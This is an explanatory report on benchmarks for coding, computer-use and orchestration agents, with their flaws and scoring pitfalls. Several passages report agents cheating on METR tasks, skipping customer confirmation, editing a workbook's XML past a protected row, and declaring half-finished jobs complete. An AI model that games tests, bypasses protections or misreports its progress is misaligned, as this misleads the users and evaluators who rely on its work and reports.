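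These results suggest that the ability to repair a fault lies mostly in the model, so a copier could capture it. They don't show that harnesses are unimportant, because Xu and colleagues deliberately kept the information and actions similar across harnesses and so didn't test what a harness adds when it offers something new. A bad harness can also hide a model's ability. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a model tries to replace one occurrence of a function call, but the harness silently replaces all of them. A harness may also shorten a long output and cut out the test failure the model needs. With a simple harness built to avoid such problems, the AWS researchers matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark.

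Gupta and colleagues also found that models differ in which tool formats they tend to use or work better with. GPT models tend to edit through a special patch command, and Grok 4.20 does better with separate tools for viewing and editing than with one combined tool. They regard these tendencies as by-products of training. A student model trained on another model's trajectories might acquire the same tendencies and then work best in a similar harness.

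The interface also affects how many coding runs a given number of exchanges represents. If each step is one exchange, a million exchanges make up about 13,000 runs at 77 steps each, but nearly 22,000 at 46 steps each.

### How SWE-bench builds a task

Open-source developers usually discuss faults in issues, which are public reports on a site such as GitHub. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. *SWE-bench* (2023) built a benchmark from these records. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. The researchers then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

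The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository from before the repair, but it can't see the tests that will decide the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the original repair, so they check that the agent has fixed the fault. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that repair, so they check that the agent hasn't broken something else. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test of both kinds.

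The original repair in the Astropy task changes a single line, and an agent that makes the same change passes. An agent can also write a quite different repair, as long as it passes the tests. The agent doesn't have to repair the second fault that Gemini found, because no test requires it.

The method is attractive because it yields many realistic tasks and grades them without a human judge. But it relies on tests that programmers wrote to check one particular repair. They knew the details of that repair and had no reason to allow for every other correct one.

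The best model in the original paper solved 1.96% of the tasks in October 2023. Some of the failures were unfair, because the issue left out necessary information or the tests checked for details that nobody could have guessed. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and published a selection of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes this human review as the last of four filtering steps, after the automatic ones. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. Models had improved enormously, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because SWE-bench Verified omits many of the tasks that were impossible for any model.

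### Flawed tests and remembered answers

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

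The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The original fix had introduced that function, but the issue never mentioned it, so an agent that fixed the bug correctly would still fail if it chose another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task had not requested. For example, one pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

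The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where flaws are likely to be more common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached, and the benchmark would have had little left to measure.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It seems to have remembered some of the answers, because the repositories are public and developers train models on public code. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not clearly specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace includes a statement that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

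OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over as many as 15 turns. Each model could reproduce an original fix or details of a task description word for word. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

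### SWE-bench Pro and larger repairs

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, made SWE-bench Pro to test longer and more realistic work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter first marked 286 tasks as possibly broken. Software agents under human supervision reviewed these and confirmed 200 (27.4% of the public set), while a separate review by engineers, with five assigned to each task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public set was broken.

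Some tests were again too strict, and some task descriptions omitted or contradicted what the tests required. Other tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose them in only 4.1%.

These errors both raise and lower scores. If about 219 of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A score of 80.3% means roughly 587 successes, so at least 75 of them must have come from broken tasks. Lenient tests, lucky guesses or remembered answers would explain some of these. Gupta and colleagues also found that the public version of the benchmark contains the later history of some repositories, where an agent can find the original repair. This raised the measured success of affected models by up to 6.9%.

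The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole set, which estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two audits may agree fairly well. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June. OpenAI named no successor, but called for tasks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models.

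There are many other benchmarks of this kind. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists variants for Java and other languages, tasks with pictures of faulty user interfaces, and FEA-Bench, in which an agent adds a feature to a repository. The AWS researchers ran 17 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on Deep-SWE, a set of 113 tasks from the company DataCurve that need much bigger repairs than those in SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro.

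GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 solved the same share of Deep-SWE tasks, and both rarely undid useful work. In successful runs, Sol had typically written half of the repair by 41% of the way through, and Grok by 69%. Larger tasks still need tests that accept every correct solution, and these probably become harder to write as the number of possible solutions grows.

### Terminal-Bench

Programmers do much of their work outside the source code, such as installing software, configuring a server or recovering a damaged file. Terminal-Bench tests an agent's ability to do such work through the command line. Each task consists of a written instruction and a container, an isolated computer system that starts in the same state every time. The agent works in the container until it stops or runs out of time, and then a program checks the container's final state.

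Like τ-bench, Terminal-Bench grades the final state of the system, whatever route the agent took to reach it. That state includes any services the agent has started and any files it has forgotten to remove. SWE-bench instead takes only the agent's changes and applies them to a fresh copy of the repository for testing.

The second version of the benchmark has 89 tasks, with limits on memory and working time that make its scores sensitive to the machines used to run the test. If a provider's servers respond slowly, the agent gets less done before time runs out. Gupta and colleagues found that server speed, the number of tasks sharing a machine, how commands were grouped, and the limits themselves could each change a score by 5 to 10 points.

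Most developers publish scores obtained within the limits, but Alibaba publishes Qwen scores obtained without them, so comparing the two directly is misleading. AWS ran each model five times and compared every published figure with its own result under the same conditions. It reproduced or exceeded all 15 published figures in its main comparison. The developers therefore seem to have reported their scores honestly, but a gap of a few points between two models may come from the equipment used in the tests.

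### METR's time horizon

A percentage on a benchmark does not show how much work a model can take over. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses ability as a length of human working time instead. It records how long skilled people take over each of its tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

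P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, and METR calls this value of h the model's 50% time horizon.

With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, an agent would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. These lengths are the time a human would need, so the agent may need only a few minutes for either. The 50% chance of success at the horizon is too low for most unsupervised work.

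The measure works well as long as METR has plenty of tasks on both sides of the horizon. Once an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon, the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half, lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a few results. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and β is again 1. An agent that succeeds at 40% of them has a horizon of about 11 hours. Raising the success rate from 80% to 95% raises the horizon from 64 hours to 304 hours.

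These numbers are invented, but METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The model sometimes cheated, meaning it obtained a passing result without doing the task as intended. Its horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. A cheated attempt lowers the curve if counted as a failure and raises it if counted as a success, and even a few such attempts have a large effect at the far end of the scale.

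Neither way of counting cheated attempts is clearly right. Counting one as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show, but counting it as a failure ignores the chance that the model might have completed the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. The strictest figure is the most useful of the three because, assuming METR noticed nearly all of the cheating, it shows that the model could do some work that takes people more than a day. The highest figure is weak evidence of whether the model could complete a seven-week project.

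A copier who keeps every passing run will also keep runs that cheated without being detected, much as τ-bench scoring counts runs as passes even when the agent skipped the customer's confirmation.

### Passing tests and accepted work

Maintainers consider more than test results before merging a change. They may want readable code that follows the project's conventions, and they may reject a correct fix because it touches too many files. OpenAI observes that issues and pull requests are often part of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. An agent in SWE-bench, by contrast, submits one answer and receives no comments.

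In real use, programmers seem to reject much of the code that agents write. Robbes and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers worked with the coding tool Cursor. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code it generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI-written code. They believed the tool had shortened their tasks by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer. The agent had limited abilities and worked interactively, so these figures are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but they do show that people can misjudge how much help they are getting.

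In another study that Robbes and colleagues cite, Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor. The main obstacle was knowledge about the repository that the developers had never written down. A benchmark built from an issue and a set of tests can hardly measure how well an agent copes with this, because either the task doesn't require such knowledge or, as in the Pylint task, the agent needs it but isn't given it.

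A copier who selects trajectories by their test results inherits these weaknesses, losing some good repairs when the tests are too strict and keeping some that a maintainer would send back when they are too lenient. Maintainers' decisions would be a better filter, and many are public, since anyone can see which of an agent's pull requests a project merged. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 2.7 million commits, or saved changes, that named an Anthropic address as co-author. But to filter trajectories by maintainers' decisions, a copier would also need the session logs, which normally stay with the programmer who ran the agent.

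## Computer use and how it is tested

A coding agent works entirely in text, but much office work goes through windows, menus and forms designed for people. A computer-use agent operates these as a person would, by looking at the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. Each step of its record pairs a screen state with an action. Hardly anyone had a reason to save such pairs before developers began training agents on them.

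### From screen to click

The agent loop is the same as before, except that the observation is usually a screenshot and the action comes from a short list. The list in *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open project led by the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, is typical. The model can click, drag, scroll, type text, press a key or a combination of keys, wait, or end the task by declaring success or failure. A click has the form `click(x, y, button)`, where x and y are a position on the screen. The harness performs the action, waits for the screen to update, and takes the next screenshot.

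Some agents also read the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements intended mainly for assistive tools such as screen readers. *Agent S* (2024) gave its model both the tree and a screenshot. The tree supplies the names and positions of buttons, but it can be incomplete, for instance when a program draws its own controls. Wang and colleagues use screenshots alone and describe this as the recent trend.

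Suppose an invoice is open in one window and a list of purchases in another. The user asks the agent to add the invoice's number, date and total to the list and save it. A good run might look like this:

| What the screen shows | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Page 1 of the invoice, with the number, the date and a subtotal | Scrolls down |
| Page 2, with the total | Switches windows with Alt+Tab |
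| The spreadsheet, filled down to row 17 | Clicks at (212, 438), on cell A18 |
| Cell A18 selected | Types the number, date and total, with a tab between them |
| Row 18 filled in | Presses Ctrl+S |
| A dialog asking which file format to keep | Presses Enter |
| The spreadsheet, now saved | Ends the task and declares success |

Researchers call the step from "cell A18" to the position (212, 438) grounding. If each row is 20 pixels high and the harness halves the screenshot's width and height before sending it, a model that aims for the middle of the row and misses by 6 pixels on the smaller image will miss by 12 on the real screen. It will then click a neighbouring row, perhaps row 17, where the agent's typing would replace an earlier invoice. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites AppAgent, a smartphone agent, as a case where a model can identify the right element and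 still fail because of a grounding error.

The ScreenSpot tests measure grounding separately. As HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* explains, a model gets a screenshot and an instruction and must point to the right place. ScreenSpot-Pro uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software. OpenCUA's largest model scored 60.8% on it in 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

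Planning across screens is a separate skill. An agent that always clicks in the right place could still copy the subtotal from page 1 because it never looked for a second page. It also has to remember the figures when it switches windows. OpenCUA's models work with three screenshots of history by default, so if the agent had to open the spreadsheet and scroll a long way down, the invoice would no longer appear in those screenshots. The agent would then have to rely on what it had written down about the total.

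The agent must also notice when an action has not worked. If it stops after Ctrl+S, the figures are on the screen, but the dialog is still open and the file on the disk has not changed. XLANG Lab's researchers found that agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks. In one task, an advertisement drifts across a booking site. The agent aims correctly at the close button, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives, whereas a person would follow it with the mouse.

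Most benchmarks score only the final result, so they can't separate these failures. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models aligned with human judgement to decide which subgoals an agent met. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original tasks. Misplaced clicks were still among the important failures. *OSWorld 2.0*, by contrast, attributes most failures on its longer tasks to lost information and missing checks. Both findings can hold, because an agent that rarely misclicks has more opportunities to fail in other ways.

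### Clicking or writing code

An agent with a command line could write a short program to extract the invoice's text, append a row to the spreadsheet file and save it. This might take two or three exchanges instead of seven, with no screenshots. For 500 invoices, clicking would take about 3,500 exchanges, but the program could process them all in one run if they shared a layout.

An agent working through code can reach only what has a file format or a programming interface. The graphical interface gives it access to almost anything a person can use, such as an old company portal that accepts expense claims only through a web form. The graphical interface also enforces rules that code may bypass. In one task of *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's XML directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked closer to the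 visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed one of the approvals. In another task, both methods worked because the agent could recover everything it needed from the underlying data.

Models favour different methods. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, program interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 wrote roughly a quarter as much text per task and cost less, but the two models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show how much clicking adds to the cost. MiniMax M3 switched between methods most often and scored zero in 45% of its runs. It was also a weaker model, so the switching may result from its difficulties.

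An agent should probably use code when the data are structured, the job is repetitive and it can read the result back to check it. It has reason to use the graphical interface when the application maintains formulas, layouts or permissions that a direct edit could damage. It is often best to write the data with code and then inspect the file in the application. However, agents don't always have good reasons for avoiding the interface. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the runs examined for safety.

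Some tests now let agents choose how to operate a computer. OSWorld-MCP (2025) gives them tools they can call as well as the screen, and WeaveBench has 114 tasks that combine graphical interfaces, command lines, code and browsers. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a command line to a benchmark on which most of the official comparison runs used only the graphical interface. Its scores therefore reflect access to the command line as well as a different harness.

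### Recordings of screens and actions

The public web contains billions of pages and a long history of public code, but few recordings of people using computers that include their mouse and keyboard actions. A tutorial video shows the pointer move and a menu open, but doesn't record which keys the presenter pressed. Recordings of ordinary work are even scarcer. *OSWorld 2.0* notes that companies rarely publish complete workflows because they involve sensitive data, proprietary tools and trade-specific conventions. Published material tends to be introductory lessons or solutions to isolated problems.

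Wang and colleagues paid annotators to record themselves doing tasks on their own computers. The researchers' program runs in the background and captures video of the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. Annotators chose from about 200 applications and websites. The researchers asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than five.

A raw recording contains thousands of tiny events, too many to train on efficiently. Software merges them into larger actions, so that a series of key presses becomes one typed sentence and the path of the mouse becomes a single click. It then pairs each action with the screen as it looked just before. For clicks, it uses a frame from before the mouse began to move, because a later one could show the pointer already on the button and reveal where to click.

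The result, AgentNet, is compared here with several earlier collections listed by the OpenCUA team:

| Collection | Environment | Tasks | Average steps | Recorded by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Web | 2,350 | 7.3 | Yes |
| GUI Odyssey | Mobile | 7,735 | 15.3 | Yes |
| AgentTrek | Web | 10,398 | 12.1 | No |
| AndroidControl | Mobile | 15,283 | 5.5 | Yes |
| AgentNet | Desktop | 22,625 | 18.6 | Yes |

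AgentNet covers Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Moonshot AI annotated the Ubuntu part and released 5,000 trajectories from it. Two of the OpenCUA models were trained on 41,428 trajectories, so the team had more data than the public collection contains. Anthropic later described Moonshot AI as having targeted computer-use abilities.

The recordings also lack the annotators' thoughts. A model trained on screens and actions alone had performed poorly, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for each step and identify the mistakes they had deliberately let annotators leave in. Even this collection of human demonstrations therefore includes a good deal of Claude's output.

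More recent public records also come from agents. XLANG Lab publishes trajectories from its benchmark runs, including those on *OSWorld 2.0*, though many of these fail. A developer with access to a capable agent can produce similar records privately, because the developer's own harness handles both the screenshots and the actions. At one action per exchange, a collection the size of AgentNet would take about 421,000 exchanges.

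It is unclear how much human recordings contributed to the best agents' performance. The summary of XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) attributes the success of leading models mainly to large amounts of human trajectory data. But the article also reports that the highest scores came from systems built around general reasoning models such as o3, some of which had no special training for computer use. Human recordings may have mattered most for models that worked without an elaborate harness.

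### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced 369 tasks in real applications, such as an office suite, an image editor and a web browser. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can reset. A setup script opens the right files and puts the machine into its starting state. When the agent stops, a checking script inspects the result. For the invoice, the setup script would open the two documents, and the checking script would read row 18 of the saved file. The benchmark has 134 different checking functions, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site.

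In the original study, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best agent about 12%. The researchers spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark before release, but XLANG Lab later collected about 300 reported problems, and a team of about ten people worked for two months to fix them. The corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, appeared in July 2025.

Many problems came from live websites. Some had begun blocking automated visitors, and one had removed the download function that a task required. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions or overly strict checks. One required double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the check rejected one of two reasonable ways to treat the empty line between them. Another task, which required a custom background in a code editor, was originally marked as impossible because the option of installing an extension had been overlooked.

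XLANG Lab concluded that reliable rewards take more human labour than it had expected. This matters for copying capabilities as well as for testing them, because computer use has few ready-made tests like those that come with public code. Someone usually has to write each check, predict the different correct results and update the check as software changes. Collecting click data may therefore be easier than deciding which runs to keep.

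Scores rose quickly after the corrections. The best system in July 2025 completed 60.76% of the tasks. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a vendor's copy of the official table, listed 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best complete agent system. Both figures exceed the human baseline of 72%, but the researchers measured that baseline on the uncorrected tasks. Some of the people may have failed because of faulty checks, so a new group might do considerably better on OSWorld-Verified.

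### Tests on the web

Web tests involve the same trade-off between realism and stability. WebArena runs its own imitation sites, including shops, forums and a code repository, so every agent sees the same pages. Online-Mind2Web uses 300 tasks on 136 live websites, where an agent may encounter pop-ups, redesigned pages and changing stock. According to HackerNoon, its leaderboard records cost as well as accuracy. REAL has 112 tasks on replicas of major sites. It separately scores whether an agent found the right information and whether it took the right actions. An agent asked to return a parcel, for example, could find the correct policy but never submit the form.

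Leading models now score close together on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A high score requires persistent searching, but it is weak evidence that the agent could change a hotel booking through an unfamiliar form.

### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, when leading agents already completed about 80% of the original OSWorld tasks. The new version has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks. The lab built 31 web services, such as an email inbox, a bank and a team chat, to avoid the problems with live sites.

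In one task, the agent must file an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal. It has to read the company's guide, match receipts in the email account against bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask a simulated user before submitting anything. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints that the final state has to satisfy. Programs check most of them, and language models decide about 12% of the total score.

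These are some of the paper's results, with up to 500 steps per task. The first three models could perform several actions per step, while Kimi performed one.

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.5 |
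| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $6.6 |

None of the models compared by task length completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. But many short tasks were also difficult. Of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that five models had an average partial score below 0.3. METR's time horizon, which predicts an agent's success from human working time, may therefore fit coding better than computer use, where a two-minute task can fail because a window moves.

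*OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a newer test from November that extends long tasks to phones as well as desktops and the web. Agents still performed well below people on this test.

### Full and partial credit

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so it isn't directly comparable with the 20.6% from June, which counts only fully completed tasks.

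Let s_i be the share of the available points that an agent earns on task i, and let N be the number of tasks. Then

full completion = (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N

partial score = (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_N) / N

Suppose two agents attempt five tasks, each with ten equally weighted checkpoints:

| Agent | Checkpoints passed in each task | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 54% |
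| B | 8, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0% | 72% |

Agent B has the higher partial score but has never finished a task. A company using them to file expense claims would get one usable claim from A and none from B, although B's unfinished claims might be quicker for a person to complete. The full-completion rate can't exceed the partial score, so with a partial score of 72.6%, Astra's full-completion rate could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%.

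Actual runs can also rank differently on the two measures. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 at "high" reasoning effort completed 36.9% of the tasks, with a partial score of 68.9%. At the next level up, its partial score rose to 73.1%, but it completed only 33.3% of the tasks. At maximum effort, it completed 44.3% with a partial score of 77.7%, the leaderboard's best published pair. As a rough guess, Astra would complete about a third of the tasks if it turns partial progress into finished tasks at a similar rate.

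The tasks also differ. The 20.6% comes from the full set in the June release, whereas OpenAI used the part of the August release that works without internet access. In OpenAI's table, Opus 5 has a partial score of 70.2%, about seven points below its best result at Snorkel. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the two releases differ in tasks and grading and that Anthropic modified both for its run of Claude Fable 5.1. The safest comparison is within OpenAI's table, where Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. OpenAI estimates Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

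The same caution applies to newer announcements. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the November model, Astra, led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. These were also partial-credit scores, and they covered 122 tasks for Astra but only 113 for Fable.

A copier who keeps only fully completed runs gets cleaner data but pays more for it. At the June prices, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and finished one task in five, or roughly $350 per completed run. Keeping partly successful runs would yield far more material, but the checkpoints cover only the final state. They can show that the claim has the wrong total, but not which of several hundred actions caused the error.

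## Orchestration of long tasks and how it is tested

Orchestration is the ordering and coordination of many steps, tools or subordinate agents towards one goal. A single tool call requires a function and its arguments, but orchestration also requires deciding which calls the goal needs, which must come first, which agent should make them, and when the work is finished. An agent filing the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 may handle the inbox, the bank records and the portal well and still file the wrong claim, for example because it submitted the form before reading the email that changed the claim.

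### Fixed workflows

A programmer can make most of these decisions in advance. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code determines the order of the steps and calls a language model only for some of them. In *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, Moonshot AI describes a woman who wrote a Python script to automate her market research. The script checked the news, looked up past data and researched further if certain conditions held. She stopped at line 100 because she was building a multi-agent system by hand.

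*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed workflows with free-running agents on 19 tasks in areas such as finance, planning and health, using the same tools and model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The fixed workflows averaged 0.64 and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, while the agents averaged 0.56 and cost $1.66. The agents did better on seven tasks, including τ-bench's retail conversations, where the next step depends on what the customer says. A stronger model would probably waste less effort on malformed calls, so the gap may have narrowed since.

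A fixed workflow only works if somebody knows the steps beforehand. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains that this is rare in open-ended research, because each search depends on what the last one found. In Claude's Research feature, a lead agent therefore plans the work and starts subagents to search for different parts of the answer.

### Splitting a goal and running parts in parallel

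One of Anthropic's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The agent first needs a list of the companies. It can then look up their boards in any order, or all at once, because no look-up depends on another's result. It needs all the results to compile the final list. The multi-agent system split the question this way and answered it, while a single agent searched slowly from one company to the next and failed.

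Moonshot built a similar arrangement into its Kimi K2.5 model. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an "agent swarm" in which an orchestrator divides a task into dissimilar parts that run at the same time. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K2.5 measures the length of such a run in critical steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (S_main + max S_sub)

S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, and max S_sub is the number taken by the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes 5 steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30. The run has 57 steps in total, but 35 critical steps (5 + 30). Dividing the 30-step job into two jobs of 15 steps reduces the critical steps to 20, while dividing the 10-step job instead leaves them at 35.

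Some tasks can be divided among agents more easily than others. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that most coding work has fewer independent parts than research, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. It has since had sixteen Claude agents build a C compiler in parallel (Zhang, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*).

### Delegating to subagents

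According to Anthropic, the lead agent should give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. Early versions of the lead agent gave brief instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

Each subagent has its own context, so the system can read far more than would fit into one. Subagents return only a short summary of what they found, which keeps the lead agent's context clear but makes it hard to notice when a subagent has left out something important. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent also had to wait for a whole group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect any of them in the meantime.

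Giving subagents different roles doesn't guarantee that they will behave differently. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes a theoretical analysis in which agents take nearly identical actions because the habits they share from pretraining outweigh the brief role descriptions in their prompts.

### Keeping notes when the context fills

Chen, Wang and Qu separate three properties that people often confuse. A task has a long horizon if it needs many steps. A model has a long context if it can read a great deal at once. The system as a whole has long-term memory if information survives from one step or session to another. An agent with a short context can therefore finish a long task if the system preserves the right information.

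Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to memory before it starts, because the harness cuts the context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A plan isn't enough by itself, because an agent that loses track of which actions it has completed may send the same payment twice. *LongHorizon-Harness* defines the state of a task as the requirements, the actions already completed, the files or other products made so far, and the facts discovered.

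Automatic summaries are risky because nobody knows at the time which details will matter later. Chen, Wang and Qu cite work in which summarising removed safety constraints that the agent had received at the start. A rule against contacting customers, for instance, may seem irrelevant for the first 300 steps and then apply at step 301. Some researchers therefore train the model to manage its own context. Sang and colleagues describe MemAct, in which the agent learns to call tools for storing and retrieving information.

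Context management can improve scores more than adding agents does. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts, the model card for Kimi K2.5 reports a score of 60.6 for the model alone, 74.9 with context management and 78.4 for the swarm. Context management without subagents thus achieved about four-fifths of the swarm's improvement. On WideSearch, where an agent has to collect many separate items, the swarm raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0.

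### Checking the work and stopping

An agent can check a result by running a test, consulting another source or asking a different agent. Asking the model to look again is less useful. Chen, Wang and Qu report that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. The choice of checker also matters. In a study they cite on monitoring agents for harmful behaviour, three different monitors did 2.4 times as well as three copies of one monitor using the same computing power, probably because copies miss the same things.

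An agent has to judge the whole task to decide when to stop. Some agents declare a half-finished job complete, while others continue too long. Anthropic's early agents kept working when they already had enough results, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, the agent doing the work doesn't also decide whether it is complete.

Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Among 84 papers and systems collected up to May 2026, he found no method that explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision of when to stop.

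### Prompting and training an orchestrator

Anthropic relied mainly on prompts to improve its research system. Its first agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so the engineers added rules to the lead agent's instructions about how many subagents and tool calls to use. Under these rules, finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents.

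Anthropic's multi-agent system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. Anthropic's multi-agent systems also typically used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens, and a fairer comparison would give the single agent the same number.

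Moonshot used reinforcement learning. It kept the subagents fixed and trained only the orchestrator, which makes it easier to attribute a better or worse result to the orchestrator's decisions. The reward was

r = λ1 × r_parallel + λ2 × r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures the quality of the final result. Without r_parallel, which rewards starting subagents, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. But an orchestrator can collect that reward by starting dozens of pointless subagents, so r_finish also rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduced λ1 and λ2 to zero, which left only the quality of the result.

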